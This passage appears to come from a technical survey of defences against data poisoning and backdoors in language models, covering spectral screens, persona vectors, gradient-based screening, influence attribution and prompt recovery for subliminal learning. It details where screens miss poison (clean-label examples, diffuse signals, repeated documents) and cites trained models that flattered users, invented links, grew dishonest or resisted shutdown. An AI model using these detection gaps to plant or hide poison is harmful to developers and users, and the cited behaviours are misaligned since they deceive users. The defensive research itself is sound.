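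An isolation forest, a general-purpose outlier detector, repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features and counts how many splits it takes to separate each example from the rest. Unusual examples need few splits, but poisoned examples that lie close together can need more, so the detector can miss them.

### From image classes to conversations

All the image experiments compare examples within a class, where clean examples resemble one another and poisoned ones differ. Conversations have no classes, so in a batch that mixes recipes, tax questions and Python code, the direction of greatest variance probably separates code from prose, or English from other languages, rather than poisoned examples from clean ones.

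Tran and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by merging cats and dogs into a single class of "pets". The screen still removed nearly all the poison, but cats and dogs are far more alike than the contents of a chat dataset. A curator could sort conversations by task or subject and screen each group separately, but the groups might be too small. The theorem's finite-sample version requires a number of examples proportional to d·log(n)/ε, where d is the length of the representation, n is the number of examples and ε is the fraction that is poisoned. For a chat model with d = 4,096 and 1% poison, d/ε alone is about 400,000.

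A language model computes activations for every token, so the curator also has to choose how to measure them. Averaging them over a long answer can dilute the effect of a short trigger, much as a long message dilutes the trigger's effect on perplexity.

Code summarisation, in which a model reads a function and writes a sentence describing it, is closer to conversation because the output is free text. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) adapts activation clustering to such models by analysing the whole dataset as one group. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tests spectral signatures on poisoned functions paired with a fixed false summary, trying each of 28 settings against nine attacks. Earlier researchers had usually scored examples along ten directions instead of one. The table shows the attack success rate after screening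 and retraining, first with the usual settings and then with the best ones. Without screening, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same inserted code every time | 0%; 0% | 98.3%; 28.1% | 100%; 42.1% |
| Inserted code that varies at random | 0%; 0% | 100%; 4.3% | 100%; 99.0% |
| Changes adapted to the surrounding code | 0%; 0% | 0%; 0% | 39.0%; 13.7% |

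The screen did best with the least poison, although the theorem implies that smaller shares are harder to find. A likely reason is that the settings in the search removed either 10% or 15% of the data. That is at least ten times as many examples as necessary when 1% of the data is poisoned, but it leaves little room for error when 10% is.

The best settings also depended on the poisoning rate, which a curator wouldn't know. With 1% poison, the attack success rate averaged 10.8% when Le and colleagues used ten or more directions and 97.8% when they used three or fewer. With 5% or 10% poison, using fewer directions was slightly better. The researchers could identify the best settings only because they had planted the poison themselves.

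The true positive rate was also a poor guide to whether the attack would survive. Its rank correlation with the success of the defence was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a more recent model, the fixed trigger still worked 100% of the time even though less than 0.1% of the remaining data was poisoned.

Function length, which has nothing to do with the poison, also affected the results. With 5% poison and representations from the CodeBERT model, the poisoned functions that the screen missed averaged 164 tokens, while those it caught averaged 126. With another model, CodeT5, the missed functions were shorter, averaging 44 tokens compared with 59 for those it caught. Chat answers vary in length at least as much as functions do, so a curator could easily remove long answers instead of poisoned ones.

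The spectral screen can also fail when the poisoned examples look clean. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) made poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. They mixed 100 of these with 800 clean images of the same class and applied the spectral screen to that class. For eight of ten pairs of classes, none of the 135 images it flagged were poisoned. For the other two pairs, it found 55 and 8 of the poisoned images. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 15.

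Saha and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned images' representations, which were close to those of clean images in the same class. Training also changed only the network's last layer, so the earlier layers could not learn to amplify the trigger. Full fine-tuning might have separated the poisoned images from the clean ones better. Still, the same problem could arise in chat data, because a clean-label conversation also has a response that fits its prompt, and the model may not represent it unusually.

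### Screening for a named trait

A curator who can name a worrying behaviour can screen for it without dividing the data into classes. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). To find one, researchers collect responses that show the trait and others that don't, average the model's activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes the vector as a useful summary of how a model represents a trait rather than a full account of the mechanism.

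The vector can score training examples before any fine-tuning takes place. Let a(x, y) be the model's activations for prompt x with the training response y, and let y′ be the response that the model itself would write. The score is

s = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

The score subtracts the projection of the model's own response because training only teaches the model what it doesn't already do. Suppose a prompt asks for a villain's speech, and the training response has a projection of 3.1 onto the "malice" vector. The model's own speech has a projection of 2.9, so the example scores only 0.2. In another example, the training response to a question about a neighbour's dog has a projection of just 1.5, but the model's own response has a projection of −0.5. This example scores 2.0 and deserves more attention.

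*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) calls this score the projection difference and also tests a simpler version that leaves out the model's own response. The simpler version took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples. The full score took 142 seconds because the model had to write its own answers, so scoring a million examples that way would take about 39 hours. Methods that estimate each example's effect on the weights took roughly 1,160 seconds per 1,000 examples.

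Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets, each half ordinary examples and half bad ones: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and maths solutions with mistakes. They ranked the examples, removed the highest scorers, fine-tuned a model on the rest and had a judging model rate how malicious its answers were. Both the full score and the simpler version worked well for opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resemble the behaviour the judge rated. On the maths mistakes, which can make a model more malicious without looking malicious themselves, the simpler version sometimes failed entirely and the full score became less reliable.

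They also tried the method on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its malice rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, and its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the simpler score ranked safest gave the same 67 on the conversation test, with a malice rating of 0.8. This shows that the method can be useful on real conversations, but the harm was slight even without filtering, and nobody had planted it.

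Other attempts to trace a behaviour to particular examples have had mixed results. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, to look for the preference-training examples that had taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse. Removing the flagged examples and retraining made this compliance much less common.

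The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a less encouraging experiment, also on an OLMo model. For most behaviours, judge models, probes and several other methods did no better than removing examples at random. Filtering out 10% of the data didn't stop the model from saying "Your feelings are valid", although fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". Training on a narrow part of the data reproduced most general assistant behaviours, so no single group of examples was responsible for them.

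When the same researchers mixed deliberately misaligned examples into harmless data, the methods did work. A judge model did best, followed by a probe. Trait screens therefore seem suited to poison concentrated in recognisable examples. They are less useful against a diffuse signal, which may leave no trace in a model's activations on the examples.

A curator can instead measure the trait in the model after a trial training run. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to do this during the run. The method computes seven trait directions from the original model and measures how far the model has moved along each one at every saved checkpoint.

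Some movement in a model's activations is normal, however. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned on a different trait. The activations of all 24 moved partly in the same direction, and this shared movement accounted for about half the size of each model's shift. Even models trained on opposite traits moved in broadly similar directions. A curator therefore needs to compare the trial model with a second one, trained in the same way on a clean reference.

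Blank and colleagues knew which trait to check, and measured how closely students' shifts matched the teacher's direction for that trait. For control students trained on clean number sequences, the match stayed at about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction.

### Describing a dataset by its features

A curator with no particular trait in mind can start from a large set of candidates. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to describe each vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a set of thousands. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as refusals or religious texts. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use such features to predict what a preference dataset will teach before anyone trains on it:

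1. Run the autoencoder on both responses in every preference pair, and group features that tend to be active together.
2. Group the pairs by the concepts in their responses, ignoring which response is the preferred one.
3. For each pair and each group of features, calculate u, the share of those features active in the preferred response minus the share active in the rejected one.
4. For each combination of data group and feature group, subtract the average u outside the data group from the average inside it.
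5. Repeat the calculation on two separate halves of the data, keep the differences that have the same sign in both, and rank them by size.

Suppose that, for refusal features, u averages −0.30 in pairs about medicines and 0.05 elsewhere. The difference of −0.35 suggests that the data will teach the model to refuse less often when users ask about medicines. The comparison with the rest of the dataset is necessary because preferred responses may be longer and so activate more features of every kind. The check in step 5 is weak by itself, since a chance difference has the same sign in both halves about half the time.

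Bhalla and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, the public post-training data for Olmo 3. They predicted how much each group of features would change, then trained the model and measured the actual changes. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation. A second version sorts the data by prompt topic, so it can find behaviours that appear only in response to certain requests. Its predictions accounted for 58%, partly because the groups it found often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

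The method found preference pairs that rewarded answers to unsafe requests, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after training. Other pairs taught it to flatter users who had speculative ideas about physics, or to add links to answers on sensitive subjects. Almost all the links the trained model produced were invented. As far as anyone knows, these patterns were accidental, but a planted one could show up in the same way.

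Bhalla and colleagues also poisoned Dolci deliberately, rewriting the responses to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts and replacing 5% of the preference pairs to teach a trait such as formality, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. The model trained to mention goblins did so in about half its answers to benchmark questions. The researchers then suppressed each trait during training, using a direction built from separate examples of it. This shows that a developer can suppress a known trait, but it doesn't test whether the feature method would find an unknown one. An invented trigger word might have no feature of its own, because the autoencoder learns its features from other text.

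Screening data from only one training stage may also not be enough. Bhalla and colleagues removed preference pairs that taught the model to write questionable fan fiction, but preference training still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. When they adapted their method to data without preference pairs, they found a much larger group of similar examples in the fine-tuning data from an earlier stage.

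## Screening by how each example would change the model

Representations show how a model processes an example, but the model learns a planted behaviour through changes to its weights. A curator can calculate the change each example would cause without training the model.

The gradient for a single example lists how fast the model's error on that example would rise with a small increase in each weight. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so reversing the gradient's sign shows how training on the example would change the model. An example the model already predicts well has a gradient close to zero. Two examples with similar gradients would change the model in similar ways, even if their texts have nothing in common.

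The gradient is easiest to picture in a model's last layer, a matrix that turns the final representation at each position into a score for every possible next token. The gradient of that matrix is

G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

Here hₜ is the representation at position t, pₜ lists the model's probabilities for all tokens, and eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Each response token adds one term, which is large if the model gave that token a low probability. A normal answer followed by an unrequested advertisement contains several such tokens in a row, and their terms may point in directions that are rare in ordinary answers.

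### GradSentry

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to screen examples. It scores each example's gradient separately, whereas the spectral signatures method looks for a direction in which the representations of many examples vary. The score depends on the gradient's singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row, in mutually perpendicular directions. The singular values are the sizes of these parts, and their entropy measures how evenly the total is spread among them.

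1. For each example, compute the gradient of the last layer's matrix, and keep an eighth of its rows and an eighth of its columns to save time.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆.
3. Divide each by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆.
4. Compute the entropy H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ and divide it by log 16, which gives a score between 0 and 1.
5. Draw a smoothed curve of the scores across the dataset, find the peaks nearest 0 and 1, and set the threshold at the lowest point between them. If there aren't two clear peaks, use 0.7.
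6. Remove every example that scores above the threshold.

Two invented gradients with only four singular values each show how the score works. Here the entropy is divided by log 4.

| Singular values | Shares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 17, 1, 1, 1 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 6, 5, 5, 4 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.99 |

Both sets add up to 20, so the score depends only on how the push is spread, not on its size. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a clean example mostly reinforces directions the model already uses, while a poisoned one must preserve the normal task and also link the trigger to a new response.

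The tests of GradSentry used Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, with four sets of factual questions and four kinds of trigger: rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words placed in two parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. With 10% of the examples poisoned, GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations. The attack success rate fell to zero, from between 50% and 99.5% without a defence. GradSentry also found all the poison at shares from 1% to 90%. With ONION, by contrast, the biblical-style attack still worked on more than 92% of prompts.

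The screen raised more false alarms on WebQA, a set of web search questions, than on the other three datasets. Zhao and colleagues' F1 scores imply that it flagged about 250 to 300 clean WebQA examples along with the 340 poisoned ones. On the other three sets it flagged fewer than 30 clean examples. When the data contained no poison, it flagged about 11% of WebQA and under 1% of each of the others. A rival method that clusters gradients flagged 48% of the clean WebQA examples.

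Scoring an example took 20 to 50 milliseconds, so a million would take 6 to 14 hours. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, as the automatic threshold flagged nearly everything when the gradients came from the model's middle layers.

All four attacks added the same phrase, an invitation to click a link, to the end of the answer, so the tests varied the trigger but hardly varied the planted behaviour. They did not cover a slanted opinion on a subject, content tied to a task, harmless facts that teach a persona, a diffuse signal, preference data, or pretraining.

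Answer length may explain part of the result. If only response tokens count towards the loss, a two-token answer contributes two terms to the gradient, so the gradient has at most two nonzero singular values. The example's score then cannot exceed log 2 / log 16, or 0.25. Adding a 12-token phrase raises the limit to 0.95. Factual questions usually have very short answers, but ordinary chat answers run to hundreds of tokens, so clean conversations might score as high as poisoned ones.

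Zhao and colleagues also tested GradSentry against an attacker who knows about the screen and dilutes the poisoned examples with ordinary text. It still found them all. They did not test an attacker who writes examples specifically to lower the score, and they limit their claim accordingly. If the signal is diffuse, an attacker might not need to do this, because each example's effect on the model can look ordinary.

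### From a bad output back to the data

GradSentry needs no information about what the poison does. Data attribution instead starts with a bad output from a trained model and ranks the training examples by their estimated contribution to it.

The most direct way to measure an example's contribution is to retrain the model without it. This is impractical for more than a few examples because training is partly random, so each removal needs many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check of this kind for 50 examples on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, which took 2,550 training runs with 50 random seeds.

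Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang brought them from statistics to deep learning in 2017. For a training example z and a bad output z′, the score is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The two ∇L terms are the gradients of the loss on the output and on the example. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A large positive score means removing the example should make the bad output less likely.

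Suppose a model has two weights and the bad output's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has gradient (2, 0) and example B has (0, 1). Taking the dot product of each example's gradient with the bad output's gradient gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Now suppose the loss curves steeply along the first weight, with a value of 4 in H, and gently along the second, with a value of 0.5. Dividing each weight's contribution by its curvature gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 2. B now ranks higher because a push along a flatter direction moves the model further before the gradients of the other examples cancel it.

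For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers therefore approximate it, most often with a method called EK-FAC that treats each layer separately, or leave it out and compare gradients. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models.

Leaving H out reduces the computation enough to run the method on a full post-training set. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, left it out and used only the last four blocks of layers. They processed the whole Tülu 3 fine-tuning set, nearly a million examples, in about an hour on eight H100 processors.

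Researchers also tested whether gradients could link the insecure code in the emergent misalignment experiments to the harmful answers it caused. For a misaligned Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. For a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

### Finding planted examples

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the low success rate of many such methods to the gradients they use. The effect of one example is spread over billions of weights, and short responses tend to have larger gradients whatever they contain. The paper instead proposes representation-gradient tracing, which calculates how the model's internal activations, rather than its weights, would have to change to produce a response.

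For each training example, the method joins two vectors: the representation at the last token of the prompt and the gradient of the representation at the first token of the response. It builds the same combined vector for the bad output, then ranks the training examples by how closely their vectors align with it.

Li and colleagues planted three kinds of bad data in ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. If n examples were planted, the table shows what share of the n top-ranked examples were planted ones. The LESS method compares weight gradients by direction and ignores their size.

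| Method | Trigger poison (250 of 5,000) | Harmful answers (250 of 5,000) | False facts (100 of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Influence functions | 4–6% | 10–23% | 28–43% |
| LESS | 5–8% | 24–29% | 18–26% |
| Representation-gradient tracing | 99.7–99.9% | 97–99% | 88–98% |

The trigger result is less impressive than it looks, because the method may have matched prompts that shared the trigger instead of measuring what each example contributed. The trigger was a fixed token at the start of the planted prompts, and the prompts that produced the bad outputs contained it too. Matching on the trigger would still help a curator who has found one triggered output. But the experiment measured only whether the planted examples ranked highly, not whether removing them stopped the behaviour.

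A slanted opinion is harder to trace. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) reused a poison that Yan and colleagues designed in 2024 to make a model negative about a chosen subject. They added 50 biased examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with answers. The response in a typical biased example answers the question and then adds a sceptical remark. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B gave 40% more negative answers about Biden and 60% more about abortion.

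Panda and colleagues wanted scores that would stay consistent when someone repeats the training. In a small test with handwritten digits, swapping the order of two images greatly changed the influence score of one of them. Their method therefore measures, during training, how closely the gradient of a batch of data matches that of the bad output, both with and without the example. The easier the two sets of measurements are to tell apart, the higher the example's score.

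The top 20% of this ranking contained more than 60% of the poisoned examples about Biden, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking. A reviewer who read that top 20%, about 220 examples, would find about 30 of the 50 poisoned examples about Biden and miss about 20. The ranking used test questions about Biden, and a curator who already suspected that subject could instead search the batch for his name.

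### Poison that repeats itself

Attribution is difficult when many examples teach the same thing, as they usually do in planted patterns. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents about it. When one document taught each fact, an attribution method called TRAK ranked that document first about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, fewer than 10% of them were among TRAK's top 50. For EK-FAC, another attribution method, the figure fell from 70% to 45%.

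Yu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the factor of 1 − p in each token's gradient, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Early in fine-tuning, this factor makes surprising tokens stand out. Once the model has learned the response, it makes those same tokens hard to detect. If p has risen to 0.99 for the token that states the fact, the factor reduces that token's gradient to a hundredth, while a filler word with a p of 0.5 keeps half. Averaging over the document then obscures the important token's contribution.

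Their remedy is to remove the factor and count only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and many misleading documents that resembled the question, this raised the share found by a simple gradient comparison from 1% to 100%. Keyword search also did well throughout because the invented names appeared in both the question and the documents, but a curator can't rely on that when the poison and the bad output share no words.

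Repetition also limits the usefulness of even a perfect estimate of each document's effect. If 250 poisoned documents plant a behaviour, removing any one leaves 249, and the behaviour would probably survive. Each document's effect is then close to zero, even though together they cause the behaviour.

### Do the scores predict what removal does?

Removing a group of highly ranked examples and retraining is a fairer test, but it has produced conflicting results. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

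Each result came from 12 training runs, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance. Paulo and colleagues also trained models on separate tenths of the data. Training on the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. Kowal and colleagues also found that removing influential examples reliably reduced misalignment, although standard influence functions tended to favour examples with similar syntax over those with similar meaning.

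The ranking was informative in Paulo and colleagues' experiment, but a curator who used it to clean the data would still have ended up with a badly misaligned model. All the examples were harmful, and even the lowest-ranked ones could misalign a model by themselves.

Scores can also miss relevant data when the rest is harmless. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and kept only the test cases that the model got right with those sentences and wrong without them. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained it, compared with at most 35% for facts. Many of the others were still related, for instance by mentioning one of the two names in the fact.

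The least favourable evidence comes from *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. In that study of an OLMo model, targeted removal rarely beat random removal, and refusal was the main exception. For the control experiment, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and had each method choose 6,000 to remove.

| How the examples were chosen | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
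|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Probe on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge model reading the text | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC used the most compute of these methods and was only slightly better than chance at reducing misalignment. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that a text classifier separated bad advice from good almost perfectly, and better than influence scores did. When the poisoned examples are visibly bad, screening their text takes less compute and is more accurate than calculating gradients.

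In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects in four models, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples changed the behaviour much more than rewriting those in random examples.

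They saw a similar contrast with refusals of harmful requests. On one jailbreak test, where higher scores are safer, the original model scored 0.792. Rewriting the examples ranked most helpful to refusal, so that they taught it more strongly, raised the score to 0.880, compared with 0.795 for rewriting random examples. Deleting the top-ranked examples should have made the model less safe, but the score barely fell, to 0.784. The ranking had therefore found examples that matter, but it predicted the effect of deleting them badly. An influence function estimates the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, so it can be inaccurate for a change as large as deleting hundreds of examples and retraining.

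### Attribution without an incident

A curator screening for unknown poison has no bad output to trace back to training examples. A trial training run may not produce one either, because a backdoored model behaves normally until somebody supplies the trigger. Attribution is better suited to investigating a problem that a user or tester has already found. A few confirmed poisoned examples may then reveal the trigger and lead to the rest.

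A curator can compute the gradient of any text, so the bad output doesn't have to come from the model. Reddy and colleagues used a public collection of unsafe responses as their target and removed the 20% of Tülu 3 examples whose gradients matched it best. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated jailbreak attack and kept most of their other abilities. Filtering with a judge model reduced vulnerability less. Many of the removed examples looked harmless, including failed attempts to use a tool and arithmetic word problems.

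Nobody had planted those examples, but the same procedure could catch poison that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a curator can guess that an attacker might want this. A curator would have much less reason to assemble a target set of poems that mention Honduras or answers that express a fondness for owls.

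## Recovering in words what a batch would teach

Ranking examples is of little use if each one shifts the model by the same tiny amount. A curator can instead ask what the batch as a whole would teach a model. This question also matters when nobody has tampered with the data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, mention that a business-skills dataset Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 turned out to make the deployed model more dishonest.

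The easiest approach is to read the batch and predict what it would teach a model. Ye and colleagues built thousands of small datasets that look like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way, such as making it resist shutdown. When machine-learning researchers tried to predict the side effects of 64 datasets, they were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. A frontier language model was right in 86%.

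Reading the data works worse on the number sequences used in subliminal learning, where a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. Anthropic reports that language models couldn't reliably detect the trait in the data, either as classifiers or with many of the examples in their prompt.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, an August 2026 study, suggests a reason. If a cat-loving teacher model wrote more nines because people say cats have nine lives, a clever reader might notice. The researchers tested for meaningful links like this by adding random noise to a model's weights, then using the noisy model as both teacher and student. If the effect depended on such links, the noise should have weakened it, but the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. The trait therefore seems to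 pass largely through accidental connections in the weights, although the experiment doesn't prove it. A reader who doesn't share those connections has little to go on, but the model itself can still be used to find out what the data would teach.

### Why the hidden instruction fits best

In September 2026, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduced SALVE (search-aided latent verbalization), which searches for the system prompt under which the model would have been most likely to write the batch.

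Suppose a model wrote each response y to a prompt x under a hidden instruction s*. For any candidate instruction s, the average loss is

L(s) = E[−log P(y | x, s)]

Adding and subtracting log P(y | x, s*) splits the loss into two parts:

L(s) = E[H(P(· | x, s*))] + E[D(P(· | x, s*) ‖ P(· | x, s))]

H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the responses are even to someone who knows the instruction. It doesn't depend on s. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting with s instead of s*.

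The divergence is never negative. For any two sets of probabilities P and Q, log z ≤ z − 1 implies that

−D = Σ P log(Q/P) ≤ Σ P(Q/P − 1) = Σ Q − Σ P = 0

The divergence is zero when s is the hidden instruction, so no other instruction can predict the responses better on average.

For example, suppose the hidden instruction makes the model continue a list with 7 in 70% of cases and with 4 in the rest. Three candidate instructions would give these losses:

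| Probability of 7 under the candidate | Average loss | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.154 |

A candidate that exaggerates the pattern does worse here than one that misses it.

In theory the best instruction is unique, because two different instructions almost never give exactly the same probabilities, but a paraphrase can come close enough for a curator's purposes. The proof also assumes unlimited data, unfiltered responses, and sampling from the model's full probabilities. The researchers' tests violated all three assumptions, so the proof explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

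### From a soft prompt to sentences

There are far too many possible instructions to try them all. SALVE first solves an easier problem, in which the prompt doesn't have to consist of words:

1. Put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would normally go. A model converts every token into a vector anyway, so it can process this "soft prompt" even though the vectors match no real tokens.
2. Keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the vectors by gradient descent until the model predicts the batch's responses as well as possible.
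3. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, and sample 64 possible opening sentences.
4. Put each sentence in place of the soft prompt, measure the loss on 256 examples from the batch, and keep the four sentences with the lowest loss.
5. Sample 16 continuations of each of the four, score the 64 longer texts in the same way, and again keep the best four.
6. Repeat step 5 until there have been 12 rounds, then return the text with the lowest loss from any round.

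Step 3 relies on an ability that researchers don't understand well and that often fails. The model may give a stock description of a helpful assistant or repeat the request. The search by loss discards most of these failures. It can work sentence by sentence because the loss of an opening generally predicts the loss of the complete text. One run on 10,000 number sequences took about an hour and a half on a single A100 data-centre processor.

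### Results on numbers and preference pairs

The main test used number sequences that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote after being told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The researchers ran each method five times per animal and counted how many of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal.

| Prompt | Average loss on held-out data | Prompts naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden instruction | 0.410 | – |
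| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| SALVE without the sentence-by-sentence search | 0.441 | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO, an earlier soft-prompt method | 0.445 | 17 of 20 |
| GBDA, a gradient-guided search over tokens | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen's default system prompt | 0.516 | – |
| OPRO, in which GPT-5.4-mini proposes prompts | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |

Five other search methods also scored 0 of 20. One of SALVE's prompts for the cat data described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". With SALVE's prompts as system prompts, the model named the target animal in 88% of its answers, compared with 5% under the default prompt.

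The soft prompt seems to matter most, since all three methods that put one into words did well. GBDA's prompts fitted the data nearly as well as SALVE's but were gibberish, so low loss alone isn't enough. OPRO's prompts were readable but generic, though it succeeded in all five runs when the hidden instruction was to use only the digits 6 and 7, a pattern easily visible in the answers.

The second test is closer to a curator's work because it used real text. The researchers applied the selection score for preference pairs to the public Tulu 2.5 collection and kept the 25,000 of 740,000 pairs that leaned most towards sycophancy. They made another batch in the same way for misalignment. They used a small OLMo model to select the pairs, then ran SALVE three times on each of five models, four of them unrelated to the selector.

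Recovered prompts don't always name a trait, so Claude Sonnet 5 read each one and made five predictions about how the data would change a model. A judge checked whether any prediction matched the true trait. Repeating this ten times gave each prompt a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.62 for sycophancy and 0.74 for misalignment.

Individual runs varied widely around these averages. For sycophancy, 5 of the 15 prompts scored 0.1 or less. One of them told the model to be mean. Another, from Qwen, asked for sarcasm, inside jokes and pictures of cats, and a curator who relied on it might have searched the data for the wrong trait. Several runs on more than one model are therefore much safer than a single run.

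As a control, the researchers ran SALVE on 25,000 pairs drawn at random from the same collection. All 15 prompts scored 0 for misalignment, and 13 scored 0 for sycophancy. The highest sycophancy score, 0.4, went to an empty prompt, so the auditing model sometimes guessed sycophancy without evidence. Such guesses may have contributed slightly to some of the successes on sycophancy.

### A direction that several datasets share

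SALVE needs only one batch, but a curator who has several datasets from the same teacher, such as code, maths solutions and news summaries, can compare how each changes a model's weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) call their version of this comparison STIFLE in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. They reason that different tasks teach different skills to different degrees, while a teacher's trait affects everything it writes in much the same way.

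The curator fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each of m datasets and records the change in weights, Δⱼ. The mean change is Δ̄, and the scatter matrix describes how the changes vary around it:

S = (1/m) Σⱼ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ

The estimated trait direction is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which the datasets disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights can change in only two directions, one for the trait and one for a skill:

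| Dataset | Change along the trait | Change along the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 0.9 | 2 |
| Lists of names | 1.1 | 2 |
| Maths solutions | 0.9 | 10 |
| Code | 1.1 | 10 |

The mean change is (1, 6), which points mostly towards the skill. But the variance is 0.01 along the trait and 16 along the skill, and the two don't vary together. Dividing each mean by its variance gives (100, 0.375), which points almost entirely towards the trait.

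In a real model, the scatter matrix S would be enormous. The experiments used adapters with about 20 million weights, so S would have about 400 trillion entries. But nine datasets can differ from their mean in at most eight independent directions, so the curator can get the same answer by solving a nine-by-nine system of equations.

Egan and colleagues prove that the method works under three assumptions:

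- Every dataset pushes the model towards the trait, and the strength of that push varies much less, relative to its average, than the push towards any shared skill.
- Datasets that teach more of a skill don't systematically teach more or less of the trait.
- Whatever is peculiar to each dataset roughly cancels out in the mean, and doesn't vary along with the trait or the shared skills.

The inconsistency of a push is its variance divided by its squared mean. If the trait's inconsistency is ρ₁ and every shared skill's is at least ρ₂, then the fraction of û's squared length that lies outside the trait's direction is at most (ρ₁/ρ₂)² plus a small error. In the example, ρ₁ is 0.01 and ρ₂ is about 0.44, so (ρ₁/ρ₂)² is about 0.0005. The proof covers cases where the mean change contains at least as much skill as trait. If the trait is much larger than the skill, the plain mean already points towards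 the trait.

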